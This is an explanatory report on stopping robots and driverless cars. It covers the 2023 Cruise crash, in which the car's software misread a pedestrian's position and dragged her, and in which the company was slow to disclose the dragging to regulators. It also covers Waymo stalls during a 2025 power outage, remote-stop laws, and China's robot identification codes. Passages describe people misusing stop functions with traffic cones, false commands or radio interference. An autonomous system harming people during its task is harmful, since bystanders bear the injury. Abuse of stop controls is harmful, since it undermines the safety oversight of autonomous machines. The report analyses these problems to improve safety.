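A humanoid that loses power falls quickly. Suppose its joints lock and it pivots at the feet like a rigid pole with all its mass at height *h*. A small initial lean θ₀ then grows roughly as θ₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*h*)), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If *h* is 0.9 metres, a 1° lean grows to about 14° after one second, and half a second later the robot is most of the way to the floor. If its knees go limp instead, it will probably hit the floor sooner.

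A 60-kilogram robot of this shape releases about 530 joules as it falls. That is more than six times the 80-joule threshold at which European rules require a drone's operator to register, although only part of the energy would reach a person underneath.

A category 1 stop would let the robot kneel before it switches off, but kneeling takes time, and a person caught in the robot's arm needs the arm to stop immediately. The robot also needs working sensors and balance software to kneel safely, and a fault in those may be the reason someone pressed the stop button.

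Established standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks are mostly written for machines that are stable once they have stopped. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which include two-legged robots and wheeled ones that have to balance. The standard was still a draft in 2025.

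Until engineers have a reliable way to lower a robot safely to the ground, the simplest protection is to keep people further away than the robot's height, in case it falls. A factory can mark out such an area, but a shop assistant robot has to work next to customers. The ISO draft covers only industrial use. A duty to stop using a robot, like the one in San Mateo County's permit, is easier to meet because staff can sit the robot down first.

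### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The best-documented case of a harmful stop involved a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) filed two investigation reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with officials and one by the engineering firm Exponent on the car. Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and criticised the car's design.

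Cruise graded faults in its cars from 1 to 5, with higher grades for faults that left the car less capable. A car with a grade 1 fault could finish its shift, while one with a grade 3 fault had to pull over. At grade 4 the car slowed gradually and avoided places such as junctions, and at grade 5 it stopped quickly in its lane. After a collision, the software followed separate rules and chose a manoeuvre based on what the car had hit and on which side.

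At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in central San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour, throwing her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

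The Cruise car had tracked the woman and the Nissan. Its predictions were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. She landed about 21.5 feet in front of the car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Koopman cites a calculation in the same report to argue that the car could have stopped if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. At 18.4 miles per hour (8.2 metres per second), with hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have needed *v*²/2*a* = 4.8 metres to stop. She was 6.6 metres away, so the car had about 0.2 seconds to react.

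What the car did next is much harder to defend.

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hit the woman, and its software recorded a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | A wheel slipped because her body resisted the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car |
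| 5.8 | The software detected a wheel fault and began another stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest with the woman underneath |

The car pulled over because its software misjudged where she was. Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software calculated that she was at the side of the car and made it pull over, although a frontal collision would have required an emergency stop.

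A mapping error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. Recognising her better as a pedestrian would not have changed the response, because the software treated anything that was not a vehicle the same way.

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, and might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her legs in view throughout, but the car stopped early because of the wheel fault. Koopman points out that the "immediate stop" this fault triggered was gradual and took three seconds.

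The manoeuvre was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, but it added to her injuries. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not have driven on without checking. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until its operator knows where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone underneath. He suggests that public criticism of stalled robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane so quickly.

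A remote stop button would have helped little, because the car had already been moving for up to three seconds when the staff connected. Even an instant reaction could have prevented only part of the dragging. Remote control was more useful later, when firefighters used the car's voice link to ask staff to keep it still while they freed the woman. There is no sign that the staff had called the emergency services, but a bystander had done so within two minutes.

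### What Cruise told the regulator

More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. At its meeting with the California DMV, Cruise played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of it. The internet connection was poor, some officials were not watching throughout, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved a second time. The company had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

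The DMV officials left without realising that the car had dragged her. City police, fire and transport officials, who saw the video without technical problems that afternoon, noticed the car move again and asked about it. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road safety agency also omitted the dragging.

The DMV eventually heard about it from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said the car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that the company's omission had hindered the department's assessment of the risk. Cruise had kept its driverless fleet running during the 22 days since the crash.

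Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. Cruise's leaders admitted the omission, but the finding about intent deserves some caution because Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, it interviewed no regulators, and a forensic review could not determine which video the DMV had seen. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also noted that the report left out GM's internal discussions.

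Cruise accepted the findings, updated its software and filed a recall, which covered 950 vehicles. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A regulator cannot order a fleet to stop over an incident until it learns what happened. In 2023, California's rules already allowed immediate suspension for misrepresenting safety information, but Cruise still did not point out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The California DMV's 2026 definition of an imminent hazard closely fits that crash, because it covers a substantial likelihood of causing a severe injury, or making one worse, if operations continue before an investigation is complete.

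### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers had lost power and that videos showed Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

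In principle, the cars could handle a dark traffic light by treating the junction as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm their decisions. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

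Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, 600 are waiting after half an hour, and the next car waits 15 minutes. Waymo did not publish the real figures or say how many cars had stalled.

Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, noted that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff deal with each car separately.

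A Waymo spokesperson announced a little after 7 pm that the company had suspended its service, Mission Local (2025) reported. Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. The fleet was back on the roads by Sunday afternoon.

This deliberate shutdown probably did more good than harm, because parked cars could not add to the queues at junctions as the earlier, unplanned stops had. Those stops came from a precaution that Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller and had not adjusted as the fleet grew. The company said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it removes a human check in some of the situations where the software is least certain.

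Waymo's withdrawal from American freeways in November 2026 was a more orderly kind of stoppage, since the company could simply stop sending cars there.

### What the law now requires

California, Germany and the EU have written different shut-down duties, and only California's include limits in seconds or minutes.

| Duty | Time limit | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California: answer an emergency official's telephone call | 30 seconds | How soon the car stops or moves |
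| California: connect an official at the car to remote staff | 30 seconds | How soon the car stops or moves |
| California: direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area | 2 minutes | How soon the cars are gone |
| California: send the DMV a police notice of noncompliance | 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | How soon the company corrects the fault |
| Germany: deactivate the self-driving function when the vehicle signals the need | Without undue delay | The number of seconds |
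| EU: stop autonomous mobile machinery remotely | None stated | How quickly the supervisor must act |

A California statute, reproduced by FindLaw, imposes emergency duties on companies testing or deploying vehicles with no human operator on board. The duties took effect on 1 July 2026. The person who answers the telephone must know the situation of the company's vehicles on public roads. Remote staff must be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs. Because the statute joins these options with "or", a company could arguably comply by offering only one, although a firefighter might need a car to stay still in one emergency and move in another.

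The 30-second limits suit managing an emergency scene but are too long to prevent a crash, because a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 400 metres in that time. If a car has a built-in override that lets someone on the spot move it, the company must also give police and firefighters access to the override and train them to use it. Heavy goods vehicles are exempt from the voice link and override duties, but their operators must still answer the telephone.

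To clear an area, an official sends the company a message giving the location and how long cars should stay away. The company has two minutes to pass the direction on to its cars. During the 2025 power cut, such a message could have kept more cars from entering the worst junctions. It would have done less for cars already waiting for remote help or boxed in by traffic.

Police notices of noncompliance work more slowly. An officer who stops a driverless car leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The notice must include the alleged offence, time, place and number plate, and confirm that the car was driving itself. The DMV can then ask for video and sensor data.

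Koopman told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that what happens after a citation matters more than the lack of a fine, because several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company.

In Germany, both the human technical supervisor and the passengers must be able to deactivate a vehicle at any time. A deactivated vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition rather than simply cut its power. The law describes this condition as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must do the same without waiting for an instruction.

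The vehicle must not carry out any manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has approved it. This gives some protection against a supervisor's mistake, but it would not have prevented a failure like Cruise's, because a vehicle that has miscalculated a person's position cannot reliably detect that a manoeuvre is dangerous.

The EU Machinery Regulation covers machines such as warehouse and farm robots, but not ordinary road cars. It generally applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026). Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor and alerts them to danger. The machine must not operate when that function is inactive.

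The regulation deliberately limits the supervisor to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position. The supervisor may do these things only when they can see the machine's movements and surroundings, directly or through equipment such as cameras, but need not watch continuously. The regulation also requires that an emergency stop not create additional risks, so the maker of a humanoid robot would have to deal with the danger of it falling when stopped.

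The EU's AI Act adds a similar duty for high-risk systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. According to Liu, the rules containing this duty apply to the Act's list of sensitive uses from December 2027 and to high-risk AI in certain regulated products from August 2028.

### When a remote stop adds danger

Remote stopping may add safety, but it also adds risk, even if the operator never uses it. A machine that can receive a stop command also needs a response to a lost signal, and either the command or that response can leave the machine in a dangerous place.

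A connection is most likely to fail when many people need the network at once. On 11 August 2023, several Cruise cars stalled in San Francisco's North Beach district, and the company blamed mobile network congestion from a music festival. An earthquake or a long power cut could cause the same problem across a whole city at a time when fire engines need clear roads.

The usual approach is to let the machine handle a lost connection by itself. The California DMV requires a plan for a lost connection and a redundant communications network. It also asks how a car will move a safe distance out of traffic, where practicable, after a system failure. A drone might fly to a known landing place instead of coming down wherever it lost the signal.

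This works only if the machine can distinguish an ordinary loss of signal from a collision. A car that loses its signal should usually clear the lane, but one that has hit something it cannot identify should usually stay still until a person has looked, even if it blocks the road. Koopman considers a brief wait justified then. A long wait could hold up an ambulance, so the company needs enough staff to respond quickly.

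Stopping many machines at once creates a different danger. A hundred stranded robotaxis can close a district to emergency vehicles, whereas one is only a nuisance. Many cars in a fleet can stop together because they share software, maps and remote staff. One way to reduce the risk is to bring cars back in waves, as Waymo decided to do. A company can also tell cars to finish their current trip, or stop only those in the affected area, unless the fault makes any further driving unsafe.

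People can also misuse a machine's stop function. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They needed no access to the company's systems, because the cars stopped automatically as a precaution. A passenger in a car stopped this way may be unable to get away from someone threatening them. People could similarly abuse a public kill switch on a humanoid robot, and a prankster who pressed it could make the robot fall on someone.

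Remote commands are harder for an attacker to reach but could affect far more machines. California lets officials order an area cleared using "commonly available communication methods", and the statute does not specify how a company should check that a message is genuine. Companies and officials can agree on a method beforehand, since a company has 30 business days after an official's request to set up the arrangement. California also requires deployed cars to meet industry standards for defending against false commands. Germany requires a vehicle to stop if someone gains unauthorised access to its radio link, so an attacker who only wants to stop traffic may only need to interfere with the link.

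Limiting people's authority over machines reduces the damage that a false command or a mistaken employee can do. Under EU machinery rules, a supervisor can use the supervisory function to stop a robot or move it to safety, but not to give it new work. California's emergency officials must base the initial length of an area closure on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, although the statute sets no maximum length or size.

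Drills can show whether staff could carry out a stop under pressure. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but its employees did not follow it in 2023 because it was "too manually intensive". The California DMV now requires companies to explain in their safety cases how they test their incident plans, for example through simulations or dry runs, and to give the average and maximum communication delays between cars and remote assistants. A useful drill for a fleet would include hundreds of simultaneous requests, since a test with a single stalled car would not have revealed Waymo's backlog.

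Logs let investigators check who or what stopped the machine and whether stopping helped. German law requires vehicles to store data when the technical supervisor intervenes and when there is an accident or a near miss. California's minimum recording period covers only the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's cameras recorded what happened to the woman, but most of it fell outside that period, in the nine seconds after the impact.

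## China's identification codes for every robot, 2026

Logs of this kind help investigators only if they can tell which machine produced them. In 2026 China began building a common numbering system for robots, starting with humanoids in May. In November the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published draft rules for robots of every kind, and in December it proposed nine compulsory standards for humanoids. None of the codes was compulsory as of 5 December 2026, although much of the press coverage described them as compulsory.

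### The 29-character code

The humanoid code comes from a standards committee that MIIT set up in 2025. Its members include the chairman of Unitree and a vice president of UBTECH, two of the largest Chinese robot makers, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT sets up standardization committee for humanoid robots* (2025). On 22 May 2026 the committee opened a national platform in Beijing that assigns the codes and keeps the related records.

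Each code has four parts. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) gives each part's position in the code, and Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains what each part is for.

| Characters | What they identify | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Country | Tracing robots across borders |
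| 3 to 6 | Company | Finding the responsible manufacturer |
| 7 to 12 | Model | Looking up the specifications and production period |
| 13 to 29 | Individual robot | Following one machine from factory to recycling |

Guangming Daily describes the country part of the code as the place of origin, but in an earlier pilot in Hubei province it stood for the brand's nationality, according to humanoid.guide's *Hubei Innovation Center launches humanoid robot ID numbers pilot*. A robot that a Chinese company assembled in Malaysia would get a different code under each definition.

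The format has far more room than the industry needs. Using digits alone, four characters can distinguish 10,000 companies, and 17 can distinguish 10¹⁷ robots of a single model. The code's length probably reflects the serial numbers that manufacturers already used. The drafters had to keep the new code compatible with those numbers, as VietTimes' *Trung Quốc thiết lập “căn cước số” cho robot hình người* reported, and they settled on 29 characters after repeated talks with the main manufacturers.

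Guangming Daily expects that people will be able to scan a robot's code in the street with a phone and see its manufacturer, model and production date. Those details would not tell them who is running the robot. The licence plate that Andra Keay proposed in 2020 would have shown the name of the organisation responsible for the robot, which is more useful to someone the robot has injured.

Global Times (2026) reported that by the launch, the platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models from more than 100 companies. VietTimes put the whole Chinese industry in 2025 at just over 140 companies and 330 models, so most makers had begun to take part. MIIT does not appear to have published a newer count, and IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, was still using the May figures in November.

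The share of robots that had a code is hard to work out. An MIIT official said more than 40,000 humanoids were produced in the first half of 2026 and expected over 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The 28,000 codes equal about a quarter of that forecast, but some probably belong to robots from earlier years.

Market researchers count far fewer robots. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reported that Counterpoint Research found about 38,000 shipments worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, credited the Chinese maker AgiBot with 8,400 robots and 44% of the world market in the first half, which implies a total of about 19,000. The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid. A register that every maker had to use would give a more reliable count, at least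 of the machines that met its definition.

### One robot under the lifecycle specification

The committee released a specification with the platform that covers a humanoid's life from production to recycling and applies to manufacturers, repair companies, sellers, users and recyclers. Guangming Daily identified it as a group standard, a voluntary standard that industry associations and similar bodies issue in China. A "must" in such a standard binds a company only if the company has agreed to follow the standard or if a contract or regulation requires it to.

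In China, the manufacturer of a humanoid robot assigns it a permanent code and must control quality throughout production. Every humanoid sold or used in the country must also be on file in a product information system, according to Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026).

Two years later, a motor in the robot's knee fails. If the motor counts as a key part, the repair company needs authorisation from the "managing party" before replacing it. The company must then bind the code to the robot again and repeat the tests. The code cannot change, so binding it again presumably means updating the record linked to it. Retesting is sensible for a machine that has to balance, since a slightly different knee could affect how it walks or falls.

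If many robots of the same model have the same defect, the manufacturer must recall them, CGTN (2026) reported. Before a recycler takes apart a robot at the end of its life, someone must erase its stored data and cancel everything tied to the robot, presumably including user accounts. Nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot.

CGTN summed up the scheme as "no code, no market access". The standard is voluntary, so it cannot by itself keep an uncoded robot off the market, but large buyers can have a similar effect by refusing to buy one. More than 30 leading humanoid companies signed agreements to promote the scheme, as did cities including Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and Ningbo. Unitree has connected all its machines to the platform. A small maker that hopes to sell to one of those cities may have little choice but to join.

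### The November draft for all robots

On 5 November 2026 MIIT published draft interim measures on robot identification codes and invited comments until 5 December. IT之家 noted that the draft extends coding from humanoids to all robots, including industrial arms and service robots. Many of the machines it covers are therefore fixed in place and have little autonomy.

The manufacturer would apply for numbers through an online code platform and mark every robot before it leaves the factory. Each robot would carry its code in at least three forms, according to CFi.CN's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026):

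- in digital storage inside the robot
- in characters that a person can read
- in a form that a machine can read, such as a square barcode

All three must match, last for the robot's whole life and resist alteration. An inspector can read the printed number without equipment, and the stored number may survive if the casing burns. If someone fits one robot's casing to another's body, the printed and stored numbers will not match.

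The manufacturer would have to file the code on the platform within 20 working days of marking a robot. It would also be responsible for the record's accuracy and have to keep supporting documents. A robot could therefore start work almost a month before its record appeared. If it hurt someone during that time, investigators could identify the manufacturer from the code but might not find the individual machine on the platform.

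The platform would cancel any code that a manufacturer had obtained in one year and not filed by 31 January of the next. This discourages companies from hoarding numbers that could otherwise end up on counterfeit robots. But it could also penalize a careful company. If a manufacturer obtains a code in December and marks a robot with it on 20 January, the 20 working days for filing end well after the code expires on 31 January. The manufacturer would have to file early or risk having a cancelled number permanently fixed to its robot.

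Manufacturers would file the original serial numbers of robots that left the factory before the measures take effect, rather than recall them for marking. This is much cheaper, but the old numbers are in many formats, and two companies may have used the same one, in which case a search would also need the manufacturer's name. Robots whose makers have closed could be missing from the records altogether.

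The national code in the draft differs from the humanoid code. The national code has four parts, which cover the manufacturer, product description, sequence number and "other codes". The details are in a separate national standard, GB/T 48541-2026, which a different committee is responsible for. It is unclear whether a humanoid that already carries a permanent 29-character code would need the national code too.

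GB/T marks a recommended national standard, which companies are normally free to ignore. IT之家 pointed out that such a standard becomes binding in practice once a regulation requires companies to follow it, as the draft measures would. The site also reported that the standard was still open for comment in November, so manufacturers could not yet be sure of the final format.

According to CFi.CN, all these duties fall on the manufacturer. Neither the first buyer nor a café that later bought the robot second-hand would have to register. China's drone rules, by contrast, require owners to register under their real names. The robot draft would create a register of products, so to find out who was operating a particular machine, police would have to ask the manufacturer and then perhaps several dealers.

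### How the yearly limit works

The draft normally limits the number of codes a manufacturer can apply for in a year to three times its actual output in the previous year. A company that made 10 robots could apply for 30 codes the next year.

The percentage is the same for both companies, but the smaller one would exceed its limit more easily. A single order of 40 robots from a hotel group would put it 10 codes over, while the larger company would exceed its limit only by more than tripling a production line that already makes 10,000 machines a year. A manufacturer that needs more codes can apply again with evidence of its output, but the delay could matter to a small company with a delivery date, because a robot can't leave the factory without a code.

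A company that used its full allowance every year and never asked for more would go from making 10 robots a year to 30, then 90, then 270. After *n* years it would be making 10 × 3ⁿ a year, so it would pass 10,000 in the seventh year. The formula works worst for a company that made nothing the previous year, perhaps because it was redesigning its product. Its allowance would be three times zero, so it would need the additional application for its first robot.

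A manufacturer that has been in production for less than a year, or is applying for codes for the first time, can instead base its request on evidence such as a report on its factory's planned capacity. Every manufacturer will be applying for the first time when the measures take effect, so the 300% limit should matter little until a company's second year in the scheme.

PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of consumer robots, announced its 5,000th robot on 25 October 2026 and its 10,000th two weeks later, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. At that pace it would have made about 29,000 robots by the end of the year, which would give it an ordinary limit of 87,000 for 2027. A full year at the same pace would produce about 130,000, so PrimeBOT would need the route for new applicants or extra evidence even without speeding up further.

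Planned capacity is also easier to exaggerate than past output. A newcomer with an ambitious factory plan might get thousands of codes, while an established workshop has to justify requesting a 31st. Unused codes expire in January, which limits the problem, but the newcomer would still hold many valid codes not assigned to any robot for up to a year.

### Nine compulsory standards for humanoids

On 2 December 2026 MIIT announced plans for nine mandatory national standards, with public comment from 3 to 9 December. One covers ethics, and the others cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording and whole-machine management (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*).

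The ministry was asking whether work on these standards should begin. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk (2026) stressed that they were neither finished nor in force. The plan allows 18 months to draft each one, according to 72news.ru (2026), which cited the Russian agency RIA Novosti. If work started immediately, the drafts would be due around mid-2028, and companies would probably get more time to comply.

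The ethics standard attracted the most attention because it would restrict robots that encourage people to become emotionally dependent on them. A robot would have to keep reminding users that it is a robot and let them turn off its emotional mode with one touch. Turning off that mode need not stop the robot's motors, so this control would not satisfy a shut-down requirement. UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to draft the standard. Their involvement should make it practical, but it also gives three large makers influence over rules that their smaller competitors will have to follow.

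The same standard would require every humanoid to carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an ethics incident to whoever was responsible. This would be the first compulsory code specifically for humanoids, unless the November measures take effect sooner. Making the identifier tamper-proof would be difficult. An engraved number is durable, but a criminal can grind it off. A code in a secure chip is harder to copy, but replacing the chip might still give the robot a new identity. The planned cryptography standard may be relevant, since a robot could use a secret key to prove that its number is genuine.

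The data recording standard could do more than the code to explain accidents. A useful recorder would store the robot's commands, sensor readings, software version and any human intervention, and it would keep recording after a collision. The standard's drafters will have to decide how much data the robot stores, for how long, and who may read it. Until they do, it is unclear whether investigators will retrieve the data after a crash, as they do with an aircraft's recorder, or the robot will send it live to a government server.

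Recording may also conflict with the privacy rules in the ethics standard, which would make robots delete data within set periods and require irreversible erasure when a robot is scrapped. If a robot deleted its video after seven days and an injured customer complained on the tenth, the best evidence would be gone. Suspending deletion after a reported injury would deal with most such cases.

The planned standard on whole-machine management is the closest to the May specification. It could make coding, repair checks and recycling compulsory, but its title alone does not establish that it will require any of them.

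| Measure | Machines covered | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 29-character code and lifecycle specification | Humanoids | Available since May, voluntary |
| National coding standard GB/T 48541-2026 | All robots | Recommended standard, last reported at the comment stage |
| Interim measures on identification codes | All robots | Draft, with comments due by 5 December |
| Nine mandatory standards | Humanoids | Proposed, with comments open until 9 December |
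| Standards for identity recognition, certification and electronic boundaries | Humanoids | Planned |
| Export licences | Certain legged robots, joints, software and technologies | Adopted, in force from 29 December |

### Whether the code tracks the robot

Several news outlets described the May platform as a system for watching robots in real time. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* called it a "live digital record" of maintenance, working environments, joint wear, battery condition and precision of movement. News Ghana's *China Launches Digital ID System for All Humanoid Robots* also described live data linked to each code. Jiang, in the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that the numbers would be used to track robots from production to recycling, which could mean only recording each stage of a robot's life.

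The code cannot contain live data, such as battery wear, because it is permanent and all 29 characters already have other purposes. The Next Web suggests that the code has 11 more characters than a Chinese citizen's ID number so that it can hold operational data, but that explanation does not fit the published format. Any live data would have to be in a database that uses the code to identify the robot.

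Four kinds of information need separating, because different people hold them and the rules treat them differently.

| Information | Who would send it, and to whom | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, such as maker, model and serial number | The manufacturer, to the code platform | Voluntary specification, and compulsory under the November draft |
| Major repairs | The repair company gets authorisation, updates the code's record and retests the robot | Voluntary specification |
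| Joint wear, battery condition and other live readings | The robot, to its manufacturer or operator | Press accounts of the platform |
| Location | No reported duty to send it to anyone | None so far |

The November draft deals only with the first kind. It would require a manufacturer to send the platform its applications, evidence of output where needed, the codes it has used and the serial numbers of older robots. The manufacturer would file each robot once, up to 20 working days after marking it. Because the record can be a month old when it arrives, it can't be used to track a robot's movements in real time.

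It is less clear whether robots send live readings to the state. Soha's *Trung Quốc cấp căn cước robot hình người* (2026) reported that manufacturers and operators could follow joint wear, battery condition and accuracy through the central system. If so, robots may be sending the data through a platform that a ministry committee controls, even if the data is meant for companies. Xinhua's account of the specification, which describes the duties in more detail, mentions coding, filing, repairs and recycling but no continuous transmission to the state.

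The platform reportedly records a robot's "work environment" or "usage scenario", but this doesn't establish that it tracks the robot's location. An entry such as "hospital reception" describes the type of work without giving coordinates. It could still reveal where the robot is if only one hospital in a town had a humanoid.

Officials have given critics some reason to expect more tracking. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standards committee, told Xinhua that it is hard to assign blame for an accident without a real-time, trustworthy chain of data. Yu Xiuming of the China Electronics Standardization Institute spoke of "full-territory control" of humanoids. The committee also plans a standard for electronic geofencing, which uses software to keep a machine inside a permitted area. A robot must know its location to obey such a boundary, but it can check that location against a stored map without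 reporting it to anyone. Whether the state receives robots' locations will depend largely on whether the drafters choose on-board checks or remote reporting.

Critics quoted in Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* argued that taking part in the register creates "a continuous data relationship between the state and the machine itself". The published duties don't require this. But a common code would make closer surveillance easier, because every database could identify a robot by the same code. Shopping centres could install scanners that read the code at each entrance, much as road cameras read number plates, and anyone who combined the records could reconstruct a robot's movements.

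The government may not need a live feed, because China's Data Security Law already requires companies to cooperate when police or security agencies seek data for an investigation. An agency that knew a robot's code would know which company to ask. A humanoid in a home has cameras and microphones, and its manufacturer may hold recordings far more sensitive than a serial number.

### Blame, recalls and exports

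Officials mainly argue that the code will help establish who is responsible for an accident. Xie gave the example of a humanoid that injures someone because of a defect or a user's mistake. The code can lead an investigator to the manufacturer and the right production records. That is an improvement where each company uses its own numbering system, but the code cannot show whether the user made a mistake.

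Responsibility is often divided further. In *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）*, 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe a typical robot as the joint product of a manufacturer, a model company, a cloud platform and suppliers of chips and sensors. An integrator or dealer may then install it, and the customer may connect it to its own systems. The lawyers would ask who chose the model, who set the robot's permissions, who can update or stop it remotely, and who holds the evidence needed to reconstruct its decisions.

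The company part of the code identifies only one of these businesses. Suppose a model company updates its software overnight and a shop robot walks into a customer the next morning. Investigators using the code would find the company that built the body, which may have changed nothing for a year. They would need software version records to find the cause, and contracts to determine who should pay.

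The case for the codes is stronger when it comes to recalls. If a manufacturer learns that robots 4,001 to 4,500 have a faulty battery, it can identify those machines and leave the rest in service. Repair records would help it find any other robot that later received a battery from the same batch. But the manufacturer still has to reach each robot's current owner, and the November draft does not require buyers to report a sale. A resold robot could stay in use because the warning went to its first owner.

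Officials also expect the code to help exports, and Yu hopes that common rules will support recognition by other countries. Chinese makers accounted for 97% of humanoid shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Biometric Update doubted that foreign governments would adopt a scheme that gave the Chinese state continuous access to robots. That objection applies to live data; a printed serial number should be no harder to accept than the one on an imported car, though governments might reasonably ask what else the robot transmits. The commerce ministry separately requires export licences for certain legged robots, citing their possible military uses.

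### Who controls repairs and resale

The rule on authorising repairs could shift power from a robot's owner to its manufacturer. Xinhua did not identify the "managing party" that must approve the replacement of a key part. If it is the owner, the rule mostly prevents unauthorised work. If it is the manufacturer, the company could refuse independent repairers or make them buy its parts, and an operator with one robot might have to go without it while waiting for an approved technician.

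The rule addresses a real safety concern, but retesting would address it no matter who does the repair. A rule that let any competent repairer replace the part, pass the test and file the result would give most of the same protection without letting the manufacturer decide who can compete with it.

Resale could become easier if buyers can see a robot's history. News Ghana compared the records to a used car's history report, which makes it harder for a seller to hide a replaced motor. Soha reported that a new user could check the history instead of repeating every safety test. This would help small businesses that can afford only second-hand robots. However, the history could also reveal how the previous owner used the robot, so a buyer should be able to see its repairs and faults but not where it worked.

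The effect of the ban on reselling scrapped robots depends on who decides that a robot is scrap. The ban can keep dangerous machines from returning to work after cosmetic repairs. But if a manufacturer could retire a repairable robot's code because the model was old, the owner would lose a working machine that someone else could have bought cheaply second-hand.

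## Permits for robots in shops and public places, 2026

San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, places the duties on the business that uses the robot, whereas China's draft rules place nearly all of them on the manufacturer. Since 29 October 2026, shops, restaurants and other businesses open to the public in parts of the county have needed a yearly permit for each mobile robot. They must keep a trained person on the premises while the robot works among customers, and they must stop using the robot if it hurts someone.

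The ordinance applies only in unincorporated areas, meaning land outside the county's 20 cities and towns. A café in the centre of Redwood City, the county seat, therefore needs no permit. Most residents live in these cities and towns. San Francisco International Airport stands on unincorporated land but belongs to the city of San Francisco, so the county may have trouble enforcing its permits there.

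### How a humanoid permit became a robot permit

Ray Mueller, one of San Mateo County's five supervisors, proposed the permit after hearing news reports of humanoid robots at work in Asia. On 11 August, the board unanimously passed his resolution, which only required county staff to draft an ordinance, as KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* explained. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) incorrectly presented permits and kill switches as new requirements.

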